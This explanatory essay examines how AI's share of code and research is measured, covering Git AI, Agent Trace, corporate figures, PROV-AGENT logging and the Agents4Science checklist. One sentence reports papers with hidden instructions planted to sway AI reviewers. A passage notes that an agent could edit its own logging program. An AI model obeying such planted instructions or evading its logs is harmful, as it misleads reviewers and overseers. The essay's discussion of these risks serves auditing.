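Git AI, an open-source Git extension now owned by OpenAI, focuses mainly on keeping records attached to code. Its basic method, as described when version 1.0 came out, is to take snapshots just before and just after an agent edits a file. It credits changes made during an edit to the agent and changes made between the agent's edits to a person. When the code is committed, it combines the snapshots into a list of files, sessions and line numbers, and saves the list as a Git note with the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the session. The makers refuse to guess from the style of the code whether an AI system wrote it, and call such detection "an anti-pattern".

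After a squash or rebase, Git AI works out which lines survived and writes a new note, which its makers say usually takes 5 to 100 milliseconds. According to the current documentation, Git AI loses track of a file that someone renames with Git's own command. It also loses the attributions in a squash through GitHub's website unless the team has installed extra software on the server. Many teams squash this way, so the second problem could easily matter more than the first.

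Git AI also classifies lines differently from Agent Trace. Git AI's *CLI Reference* has no mixed category, and every added line is human, AI or unknown. In a sample report from Git AI, a commit adds 93 lines, of which 81 are AI, 8 human and 4 unknown. The AI share is 87% of all added lines, or 91% excluding the unknown ones.

Earlier versions counted differently. An older copy of the README in Git AI's *git-ai* repository shows a commit as 6% human, 2% mixed and 92% AI. Another sample in it has 76 lines by AI, of which 47 count as "accepted", meaning that nobody edited them before the commit. The current reference defines accepted lines the same way but states that their number is "currently equal" to the number of AI lines. If a company plotted its acceptance rate across such a change, the rate could jump to 100% without any programmer behaving differently.

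### Ten lines under two rules

An agent writes a ten-line function inside a class and commits it. A person rewrites four of the lines and commits again. A *formatter*, a program that lays out code in a standard style, then replaces the tabs at the start of all ten lines with spaces, and the person commits that change too. Finally, the team squashes the three commits into one.

The basic method of *agent-trace CLI* is an exact-match rule, which counts a line as AI-written only if its text is identical to a line the agent wrote. A last-editor rule assigns each line to whoever last changed it, ignoring changes made by formatters. Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations*, an older page, describes nearly this rule, in which an AI system's line becomes a person's if the person edits it, and vice versa.

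| After this step | AI share, exact match | AI share, last editor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes ten lines | 100% | 100% |
| The person rewrites four | 60% | 60% |
| The formatter changes all ten | 0% | 60% |
| The team squashes the commits | 0% | 60% |

The rules give different results once the formatter runs. The formatter changes the text of every line, so exact matching finds none of the agent's work, even though the code behaves the same as before. A tool could ignore spaces and tabs when matching, which would fix this example but would not help with a formatter that splits long lines or changes the style of quotation marks.

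The last-editor figure depends on how the tool recognises a formatter. The older Git AI page listed formatters as an unsolved problem, but according to the current documentation, formatting will not turn AI lines into human ones. The reverse mistake can happen if the agent runs the formatter and the tool follows Agent Trace's advice to treat the output of an agent's script as the agent's work. The agent then gets credit for all ten lines, including the four that the person rewrote. The same function could therefore have an AI share of 0%, 60% or 100%.

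The squash changes neither column as long as the tool carries its records over. If the team squashes on GitHub's website without the extra server software, the new commit has no record, so all ten lines become unknown under either rule.

The four rewritten lines began as the agent's, so Agent Trace would allow a tool to record the function as 60% AI and 40% mixed. Someone then has to decide whether to count the mixed lines in the headline AI percentage. The documentation for whogitit, another attribution tool, has an example with 200 added lines, of which 145 are AI-generated, 12 are AI-generated but modified by a person, and 43 are human-written. The summary figure of 78.5% AI-generated includes the modified lines. Without them, it would be 72.5%.

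Exact matching is better for finding unedited copies of a model's faulty code, and the last-editor rule shows more fairly who shaped the current text. But for investigating a fault, naming a single owner is a poor substitute for the line's history. The bug might be in one of the four lines the person rewrote, and the person might have repeated the agent's mistake because the agent's version was on the screen.

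### What line records miss

Text pasted from a chat window is the simplest gap. No agent edits the file, so no hook runs. Git AI's original design counted any change made between an agent's edits as human, so it would record a pasted function as the person's own work, which is worse than recording no author. The newer unknown category may cover some of these lines. Chat programs that log what users copy and editors that log what they paste could close most of this gap, but they would have to monitor the clipboard. Git AI's makers promise "no filewatchers or keyloggers", and many programmers would probably object to a tool that had them.

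If a researcher reads an AI system's answer and then types the code herself, a clipboard log wouldn't help. The tool would record her as the author. She did type the code, but the solution may have come entirely from the answer, or she may have known it already and wanted reassurance. Better logging can't close this gap, because no log can show what she would have written without the answer.

The opposite error occurs when a person dictates a design and an agent types it. If the researcher specified the function's inputs, how it should treat empty documents and which method to use, the agent's ten lines would still count as 100% AI-written. Git AI's *How to measure the impact of AI code* acknowledges that the percentage hides this difference. It compares a bug fix that an agent completed almost alone with one that an engineer had to steer constantly, and notes that both might show 100% AI-authored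 code.

The conversation link is the most valuable field in a trace record for such cases, because a reader can follow it to see who proposed what. But Agent Trace makes the link optional and doesn't specify how long the linked conversation must be kept. On Git AI's team platform, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. This protects programmers' privacy, but an outside auditor might have a complete list of links and be unable to read the conversations.

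The difficulty of recording deletions is mostly a limitation of current tools. Agent Trace's definition of a contribution includes deleting code, but its records only identify lines that are present at a revision, so they can't include deleted lines. Git AI does better because it counts the lines that each session removed. Its display of changes also puts a name beside each deleted line, but the name is that of whoever wrote the line, not whoever removed it. A tool could easily record both names. Even then, the number of deleted lines would be a poor measure of the deletion's value.

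Much AI-written code never reaches a commit. Git AI's makers describe teams whose agents generate about four lines for each one that reaches production, and others whose agents generate around fifty. Some of the discarded code is waste, but some may have shown that an approach would not work, which is useful in research. Git AI now logs sessions that produced no code, including how much computing they used. A person would have to read those sessions to learn whether a failed attempt changed what the team did next.

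Review also produces no lines of code unless it leads to a change, so a reviewer who spends an hour confirming that the cap is safe adds nothing to the record. If an AI reviewer finds a bug and the researcher fixes it, the fix counts as hers. Tools could link each review comment to the lines that changed in response, often using data already in the pull request. But a tool can't determine how much credit the finder of a bug deserves compared with the person who fixed it.

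### Adoption and accuracy

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and Google's Jules team helped with the draft, according to Classmethod. In April Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, placed Agent Trace in the "Assess" group of its regular survey of new tools and recommended that teams using coding agents look into it. Thoughtworks saw early signs of adoption in two coding agents, Cline and OpenCode, and named Git AI as an implementation. But Git AI's documentation describes a different layout for its notes, so tools listed as supporting Agent Trace may not be able to read each other's records. In June Classmethod found no standard program for reading traces and no built-in support in Git or Jujutsu. The draft was still at version 0.1.0 in late November.

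Git AI may be more widely used. Its makers claim "hundreds of engineering teams", including many at the hundred largest American companies, though nobody outside the company seems to have checked this. con/serve's *git ai* considers the tool for research software. It suggests that the tool's records could help show which parts of an analysis were AI-generated, and asks whether they could support authorship claims in publications. The records would be weak evidence of who designed the analysis.

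Both projects now belong to companies that sell AI. SpaceX owns Cursor, according to NDTV Profit's *Taking On Microsoft’s GitHub?* (2026), and OpenAI makes its own coding agent. Companies that sell coding agents have a commercial reason to prefer counting rules that attribute more code to AI. Anyone can inspect and copy the draft and Git AI's code, which limits the problem, but a laboratory that publishes a figure for AI's share should still state which counting rule it used.

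There appears to be no independent measurement of how often these tools attribute a line correctly. Such a test would not be hard to design. Testers could have an agent and a person make a series of edits, record who made each one, put the code through formatting, rebasing and squashing, and then count the wrong attributions. They would need to report missed AI lines separately from human lines credited to AI, because the two errors partly cancel out in the total. If AI wrote 800 of 1,000 lines, and a tool missed 10% of those while crediting AI with 5% of the human lines, it would report 730 AI lines, or 73% instead of 80%.

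The closest thing to evidence is Git AI's *Changelog*, in which the makers are fairly open about their mistakes. Squash merges dropped some notes or misattributed authorship. In repositories with about a thousand commits an hour, people's notes collided and some never reached the server. The software also recorded lines between two AI edits as human-written. The makers report fixing these faults and now run automated tests with random sequences of Git operations.

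In the most troubling entry, three coding agents, including Cursor's, changed or added names for their editing tools, and Git AI's hooks stopped recognising those edits without any warning. If a laboratory's agents had updated overnight, its recorded AI share could have fallen by half only because the hook had stopped working. Git AI now recognises the new names.

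## Anthropic's and Google's figures for the share of code written by AI

Anthropic and Google have both published figures for the percentage of code written by AI across their projects, and these figures rose steeply between 2024 and 2026. Neither company has explained its counting rules fully enough for an outsider to reproduce its figures, though Anthropic has disclosed more than Google.

### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

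As of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, according to *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the company's in-house institute. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025.

A footnote defines the figure as the share of lines merged to production (the code in use) that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its attribution software has gaps and because the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that nobody wrote by hand. People therefore wrote less than the remaining 20%, though how much less is unknown.

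The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports both the 90% figure in its headline and the 80% figure. The 90% figure is a public estimate by Anthropic's leaders that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure measures only merged lines. Both could be right, since researchers often write a script, run it once and never merge it.

Figures for individuals can be higher still. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote 100% of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). His figure is compatible with almost any average for the company.

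Anthropic does not disclose how its software recognises Claude's lines, how many it misses, which repositories it covers, or who gets the credit when a person rewrites a line that Claude wrote. It mentions only problems that would make the figure too low, but attribution software can also make it too high, as in the earlier formatter example. If such mistakes are rare, 80% is a reasonable minimum for Claude's share of merged lines.

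### What goes into the percentage

Every figure of this kind is a fraction:

AI share = code attributed to AI ÷ all code counted

Suppose a laboratory merges 12,500 lines of code in a month, of which AI systems wrote 10,000. Of those 10,000 lines, 5,000 are settings in configuration files, and people edited another 2,000 before merging. An ordinary program generated 1,500 of the other 2,500 merged lines from a template. The AI systems also wrote 7,500 lines that the staff discarded.

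| Counting rule | AI lines | All lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 10,000 | 12,500 | 80% |
| Add the discarded AI lines | 17,500 | 20,000 | 87.5% |
| Leave out the AI-written configuration | 5,000 | 7,500 | 67% |
| Leave out the template-generated lines | 10,000 | 11,000 | 91% |
| Count edited AI lines as human | 8,000 | 12,500 | 64% |

The laboratory could truthfully report any figure from 64% to 91% for the same month's work. The 87.5% figure also assumes that people discarded none of the code they wrote, which is unlikely, but drafts that people never commit are hard to count.

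The share also depends on the unit counted. Counting lines gives a closing bracket the same weight as a long formula, while counting characters gives the formula more. Counting commits ignores their size. Suppose the 12,500 lines arrived in 100 commits: 40 written almost entirely by AI, 30 with a single AI-written line each, and 30 with none. AI's share of commits is 40% if only the first group counts and 70% if one line is enough.

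Which code a laboratory should count depends on what it wants to know. If it is looking for places where a model's mistakes could do damage, it should include configuration, because one wrong setting can ruin a training run. If it wants to know how its research gets done, it should include throwaway scripts, because researchers may have used one to run a decisive experiment. Neither count would measure how much work AI saved.

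### Google's 25%, 50% and 75%

Google's series starts earlier, and its wording has changed along the way:

- In October 2024, AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code", which engineers then reviewed and accepted, as chief executive Sundar Pichai (2024) told investors.
- In April 2025, Pichai restated the earlier figure as the 25% of checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions". He said it was now "well over 30%", according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025). (Alphabet is Google's parent company, and checked-in code is much the same as merged code.)
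- In February 2026, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that coding agents wrote about 50% of the code and engineers then reviewed it.
- In April 2026, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, put the share of new code that was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" at 75%, up from 50% in the autumn of 2025.

The figures of 25%, 50% and 75%, which Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) presented as points on one fast trajectory, may not measure the same thing. Code that "involves" an accepted suggestion could include a 200-line change in which an engineer accepted six words. Code that agents wrote suggests something much closer to whole files. Pichai (2026) gave investors no newer share in July's *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

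Google does not disclose in any of these statements whether it counts characters, lines or changes, over what period, or whether it includes configuration and generated files. It also does not explain how it counts AI code that an engineer edits. "Approved by engineers", like the kernel's sign-off, shows who accepted the code, not who wrote it. Google sells AI coding tools too, and Pichai gave the 75% figure at an event promoting its AI products to business customers.

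Google's own engineers have been much more precise about one narrower measure. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, describe Google's code completion, which suggests the next few words or lines while an engineer types. They define the fraction of code written by machine learning (ML) as:

accepted AI characters ÷ (typed characters + pasted characters + accepted AI characters)

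Pasted text counts only if it is under 1,000 characters and isn't a whole file. Over four weeks in March 2025, the fraction was 28.7%. Without pasted text in the denominator, it was 70.6% for the same engineers in the same weeks. Together, these results imply that of every 100 characters counted, about 29 came from accepted suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Much of the pasted text was probably existing code being moved or copied, and some may have come from an AI chat window.

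A difference in denominators may explain why Google's reported share of code written by AI fell by about half during 2024. In June, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that AI completed 50% of code characters, excluding pasted text from the denominator. Four months later, Pichai put the figure at just over a quarter. AI's actual share is unlikely to have halved in that time, and including pasted text would lower the figure by about that much, but Google hasn't confirmed this explanation.

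The formula also counts characters as AI-written when an engineer accepts a suggestion, and doesn't subtract those she later deletes. In March 2025 the average accepted suggestion added 62 characters. If an engineer accepts 62 characters, deletes 40 and types 40 of her own, the formula gives 62 ÷ 102, or 61%, but only 22 of the 62 characters left in the file, or 35%, came from AI. The formula also counts accepted code whether or not it is merged.

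Changes to the editor can affect this fraction even if the AI model stays the same. Tabachnyk and colleagues found that reusing earlier suggestions, which let the editor show more of them, increased the fraction by 41% in relative terms, enough to raise a share of 20% to 28%. They treat the fraction as a proxy for productivity. To estimate productivity separately, they compared about 36,000 developers who adopted another AI editing tool with 18,000 who did not. They estimated that adopters submitted 17.5% more changes a month than they otherwise would have, but warn that unmeasured differences, such as the phase of a developer's project, could have affected the size of the result.

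Google has probably had to change or extend its measurement method since code completion was its main AI tool, because an agent that edits files directly doesn't offer suggestions for an engineer to accept. If so, some of the increase from 25% to 75% could come from the change in method. AI's real share has surely risen a great deal as well. In 2022, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reported that ML added 2.6% of code, and a change of denominator couldn't plausibly account for the rise from 2.6% to 75%.

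### Greenblatt's examination of the 90% claim

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". News articles reported the "absolutely true" statement.

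Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, concluded that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the prediction had not come true. He thought that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but around 50% across the company. If the count included any useful code, such as scripts that run once, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He based these estimates on private conversations with Anthropic employees and on Amodei's public statements, not on published data.

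Greenblatt was unusually careful about which code should count. He included the kind of code that human employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories. He excluded code that models produce during their own training, synthetic training data and, probably, one-off code that nobody merges. He also included AI code that a person might have written but that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, such as a quickly made web page for viewing experiment results.

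This last choice is sensible for a question about who wrote the code, but it weakens the link between the share and productivity. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day while AI adds 900, the AI share is 90% and she merges ten times as many lines as before. But if the 900 lines are worth as much as 50 of hers, the value of her output has risen by only half.

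Egg Syntax disputed this guess in a comment on Redwood Research's site. The commenter argued that developers at good organisations remain responsible for the quality of the code they commit, so a gain of less than two times would mean that the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a long way. Egg Syntax would have been surprised by a gain of less than four times. This argument works if AI writes the same features that people would have written, but it is weaker if much of the additional code is for things like Greenblatt's web page, which can be well made and still matter very little.

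Greenblatt also asked Anthropic to publish an exact figure, with its method, somewhere more authoritative than an interview. Anthropic's footnote partly does this, but the new figure doesn't show when the prediction came true. Greenblatt had expected a reasonable version of the 90% mark to be reached 9 to 15 months after March 2025, and the "more than 80%" figure is from month 14. Anthropic has not claimed 90% on merged lines alone. It might already have passed that mark if it removed auto-generated code from the denominator, as in the fourth row of the table.

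### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. The introduction to Anthropic's essay also gives a multiple of eight, but relative to the average for 2021 to 2025. Output was already rising in 2025, so the two comparisons should give somewhat different multiples, and eight is presumably a rounded figure.

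With an increase this large, AI's share of code can reach 80% without people writing any less. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, almost none of them by Claude. She would now merge 800, of which Claude wrote at least 640. That leaves up to 160 lines from other sources, compared with 100 lines in total in 2024. Some of those 160 would be auto-generated, and the company-wide share may not apply to the typical engineer.

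Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity over quality. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code. Even without padding, more code doesn't always mean time saved. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so the benefit was fewer errors rather than four years of an engineer's time.

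Anthropic's staff gave a lower estimate of the gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

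## Records of experiments: PROV-AGENT's logs and the Agents4Science declarations

AI's share of merged code leaves out most of what happens in an experiment. Forty training runs might yield one chart and no merged code, and choosing which runs to make can matter far more than writing the script that launches them. A laboratory can record who did this work in two main ways. Software can log each step as it happens, or the researchers can declare who did what when they write up the results. PROV-AGENT, which logs the work of AI agents, takes the first approach. The Agents4Science conference of October 2025 took the second by asking authors to grade AI's share of their research.

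### The W3C PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) sets out a standard vocabulary for provenance records, and many logging systems for scientific computing build on it. (W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, develops technical standards for the web.) The vocabulary has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing whose history someone wants to describe, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as a training run does.
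- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People, organisations and running software can all be agents.

A small set of relations connects them. For example, a training run *used* a settings file, and a result *was generated by* the run. The run *was associated with* whoever or whatever was responsible for it. One agent can have *acted on behalf of* another, so a record can name both the AI agent that did some work and the person who delegated it.

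In PROV, the relation *was derived from* doesn't automatically hold between what an activity used and what it generated. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used that paint and generated a painting, but the painting doesn't derive from the paint. PROV has no rule for deciding when one thing influenced another, so whoever makes the record has to decide. A log could therefore show that a researcher opened an AI system's suggestion before she designed an experiment, without showing that the suggestion affected the design.

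### What PROV-AGENT adds

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend this vocabulary to AI agents. They work at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two American national laboratories where experiments often run across laboratory instruments, cloud services and supercomputers. Some agent software already logged prompts and responses, but usually kept them apart from the rest of the experiment's records, so it was hard to trace what a bad response had affected. PROV-AGENT puts everything in one graph, with these additions:

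| Class | Type in PROV | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | Agent | The AI agent |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One use of a tool, meaning a program the agent can run |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | One call to an AI model |
| `Prompt` and `ResponseData` | Entities | What the model received and returned |
| `AIModel` | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |

To capture this information, a programmer adds a one-line marker above the code of each tool and makes the agent call its language model through a wrapper. Each time a marked tool runs, the software saves its inputs and outputs. The wrapper saves the prompt, the response and the model's details. Flowcept, an open-source system that PROV-AGENT extends, gathers these records into a database, along with data on where each task ran and how much computing it used.

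This method records only what passes through marked tools and the wrapper. It also runs inside the agent's program, which is a weakness if the agent can edit that program. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant with a separate recorder, outside the agent's control, that adds a line to the log for every action and never changes earlier lines. Because a command such as "run the analysis script" doesn't show which files the script changed, the recorder also compares the project folder before and after.

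Souza and colleagues demonstrated PROV-AGENT on a planned system for printing metal parts. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next one, and another program scores the predictions. An agent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then chooses a setting. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake could spread through thousands of layers. In one example query, an engineer retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising choice at layer 2. In another, the engineer finds everything that a faulty choice affected.

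The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the queries ran on a workflow that mimicked the real one. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and don't measure how complete the records were or how much the logging slowed the work.

The closest measurement of how much logging slows a workflow is for an earlier version of Flowcept. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023) compared running times with and without logging on Summit, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The slowdown was close to zero in most tests and reached 1.7% in the hardest, which ran 100,000 one-second tasks on 1,680 processor cores. The tasks only waited for a set time and didn't call a language model, but a model call usually takes seconds, so saving its text probably adds little delay.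 Marking up every tool and persuading people to record their own decisions would probably be a greater burden on a laboratory.

### Forty runs as a graph

Suppose the laboratory with the new cap on training updates wants to know whether the cap is still useful. An agent proposes an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see its effect. The agent plans to train models with and without the cap, at six learning rates (how far each update moves the model), five batch sizes (how many examples go into each update) and four random starting points. That makes 2 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 240 runs. The researcher narrows this to five learning rates and one batch size, which leaves 2 × 5 × 1 × 4 = 40 runs. The agent launches them and produces five comparisons, one for each learning rate. Removing the cap makes results worse at four learning rates but slightly better at the lowest. The researcher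 decides to pursue that result.

In PROV's terms, with each line read from left to right, the main part of the graph is:

```
model_call      used               prompt
response        wasGeneratedBy     model_call
propose         wasInformedBy      model_call
propose         wasAssociatedWith  research_agent
plan_240        wasGeneratedBy     propose

edit            used               plan_240
edit            wasAssociatedWith  researcher
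settings_40     wasGeneratedBy     edit

runs_1-40       used               settings_40
results_1-40    wasGeneratedBy     runs_1-40
analysis        used               results_1-40
comparisons_1-5 wasGeneratedBy     analysis

followup        used               comparison_1
followup        wasAssociatedWith  researcher
```

PROV-AGENT might not record everything in the second group of lines. It can link a person to a whole research campaign, but it concentrates on the agent's decisions. The graph would contain the researcher's edit only if she made it in a program that logged her actions. If she changed the settings file by hand, the log would show that the runs used different settings from the ones the agent proposed, but not who changed them.

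| Step | What the log holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes the ablation | The prompt, the response, the model and the plan for 240 runs | Whether the researcher already had the idea |
| The researcher narrows it | Both sets of settings, and so the 200 runs she dropped | Why she dropped them |
| The agent launches 40 runs | The settings, result, machine and running time of each | Very little |
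| The researcher picks a result | The comparison that the follow-up used | Why she chose it, and which others she considered |

The missing reasons could change how much credit the researcher deserves. The log would be the same whether she dropped four batch sizes because the computers were busy or because she knew from earlier work that batch size made no difference. In the second case, her knowledge saved four-fifths of the computing without losing anything important.

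The log also wouldn't show which comparisons she rejected. She may have studied all five and judged four of them uninteresting, or opened the first chart and looked no further. If the follow-up program loaded all five files but relied on only one, the log would record all five as used. It does keep the other four comparisons, though, which a published paper might leave out. A later reader can therefore see that she picked the one surprising result out of five and should suspect a fluke.

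The log is also lopsided because it leaves out the researcher's reasons. The agent's proposal probably came with a paragraph of reasons, which the wrapper saved automatically, though those reasons may not be what determined the model's output. Someone reading the log later could easily conclude that the agent did the thinking and the researcher merely clicked, when the opposite may be closer to the truth.

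*Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), which deals with automated scientific instruments, proposes recording a "decision object" for each choice an AI system makes, with the goal, the evidence, the possible actions, the chosen action, any human override and the outcome. The list of possible actions would show what the system rejected. It recommends that people record only their reasons for important choices, such as stopping an experiment, since they don't want to explain every small adjustment. In the ablation, two sentences from the researcher would fill the worst gaps, provided she wrote them at the time. Some reasons would still be awkward to express in PROV. If she chose the result because it contradicted last year's finding, the graph would need a "contradict" relation, which PROV doesn't directly provide, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out.

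*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) also calls for records of who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action. But an approval can involve a lot of thought or almost none. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, one participant said they followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out the options with reasons. A log would attribute every decision to that person. Another participant complained of silent choices, where the agent took one of several possible routes without mentioning the others. A log would not record those choices as decisions unless the software detected them.

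### The Agents4Science checklist

Authors can, in principle, explain all of this themselves. Agents4Science, a one-day online conference organised mainly from Stanford University, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and every team to complete an "AI involvement checklist". Its purpose was to gather open evidence about AI's part in research. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, the organisers' report (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), describes the checklist and the teams' answers.

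The checklist covered four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing and interpreting the results, and writing the paper. For each stage the authors chose one of four grades and could explain their choice:

- A: people contributed at least 95%
- B: people contributed 50–95%
- C: AI contributed 50–95%
- D: AI contributed at least 95%

The conference received 315 submissions, rejected 62 as incomplete and accepted 48 of the remaining 253.

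| Grades reported | Submitted papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| D at all four stages | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| C or D at all four stages | 56.7% | 55.3% |

People tended to do more of the work on hypotheses and experimental design, and AI more of the analysis and writing. Overall, 23.3% of papers reported a D at every stage, compared with 14.9% of accepted papers. The percentages for accepted papers fit 7 and 26 papers out of 47, so one accepted paper may have lacked usable answers. Bianchi and colleagues take the lower rate among accepted papers as a sign that better papers tended to involve people more, but the evidence for this is thin. If accepted papers had matched the overall rate, about 11 would have reported a D at every stage instead of 7, and a difference of four papers could easily be chance. The share with mainly AI work at every stage was almost the same for accepted papers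 as overall.

A bigger problem is that the grades have no unit, so an AI contribution of 95% could refer to hours, words, ideas or decisions. *LECTOR* (2025), a paper on spaced learning, graded its hypothesis C because people supplied the initial direction and some existing papers, and its experiments D because people only checked that the AI's work stayed within the research goals. In the checklist for *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), the human "acted as mentor", approving or rejecting the AI's ideas "rather than directly contributing conceptual development". A person who rejects nineteen bad ideas and keeps the twentieth has done a large part of the work, but this description doesn't count that as a direct contribution to the ideas.

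The ablation would be just as hard to grade. The researchers would probably give the experimental stage a D if they counted actions, since the agent wrote the plan, launched every run and drew the charts. They might choose B or C if they counted decisions that shaped the result, and either answer would be honest. The bands are also wide enough to hide other differences, since C covers both a nearly equal partnership and a project where people did 6% of the work.

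### Limits of self-report

Authors also had a reason to choose high grades. Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities* page said the AI should be the primary contributor, "akin to a sole first author", with people as advisers. Elsewhere, the incentive is usually the opposite. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) page argues that bans on AI authorship encourage researchers to hide or play down what AI did. The same project might therefore get a D at this conference and a brief acknowledgement in a journal. The answers show how these authors described their work, but they are a poor guide to how scientists in general use AI.

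Bianchi and colleagues used automated checks to look up every reference in the papers, and found no suspicious ones in about 44% of submissions. The rest had at least one reference that might not exist. The checks also caught two papers containing hidden instructions meant to sway the AI reviewers. Bianchi and colleagues don't describe checking the checklist answers, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without logs. AI may have written some of those answers. According to *LECTOR*'s checklist, people removed leftover instructions from checklists after the AI failed to, which suggests that AI wrote at least part of the form.

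Even people who answer honestly may not remember what AI contributed. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to come up with short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with the ideas, the sentences, both or neither. A week later the participants had to identify which ideas and sentences they had produced with the chatbot. Compared with unaided work, the odds of correctly identifying an idea's source were 95% lower when people had AI help with the idea but wrote the sentence alone, and 86% lower when they had the idea alone but used AI for the sentence. Using AI for both steps partly offset these losses.

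A 95% fall in the odds of being right means a smaller fall in accuracy. For example, someone who is right 95% of the time about unaided work has odds of 19 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves 0.95 to 1, so the person would be right about 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The participants were also overconfident, rating their accuracy on ideas 12% too high. A researcher would probably remember the central idea of a year's work better than a three-word answer about ocean plastic. But she might have to recall hundreds of small choices months later, and AI-assisted research is normally mixed work, which people remembered worst.

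Declarations can also be too vague to interpret. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examined the AI-use statements of 160 papers and found that most did not name a model. A phrase such as "assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting the grammar or helping with the research itself. Even more candid declarations can lack details. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) states that AI helped to design the experiments, write the programs and interpret the results, but that exact model versions "were not consistently retained". A log like PROV-AGENT's would have saved the model's name with each call.

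A team could combine logs with declarations. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a framework that turns a record of the collaboration into a report of which decisions came from the human and which from the AI. The human then confirms the borderline cases. This relies much less on memory, but the borderline cases are still the ones that people find hardest to judge accurately and that a researcher has most to gain from judging in their own favor.

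### When the division of labour is fixed in advance

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided much of this difficulty by deciding beforehand who would do what. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a language model's "personas", or stable patterns of behaviour, by changing its weights, and the other was about detecting when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become inaccurate on new data. The papers' original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

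The agents had to do everything in between. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 each for model calls, separate funds for computing and six days to finish. They completed all the engineering, which included surveying the literature, repairing failing machines and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject"). They objected to badly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and impenetrable writing.

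The team intervened three times, to patch a bug in the agents' software, to extend the deadline by a day after the agents had submitted weak drafts, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The Agents4Science form would probably omit these interventions and show only Ds for the stages after the hypothesis. Kirgis and colleagues documented each intervention, so readers can see that none of them supplied a research idea.

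The agents' main weakness was deciding which ideas to drop and which to keep. Both reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses similar to their own first approaches, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A record of who originated each hypothesis would have made the agents look quite capable, because it would have left out these later decisions.

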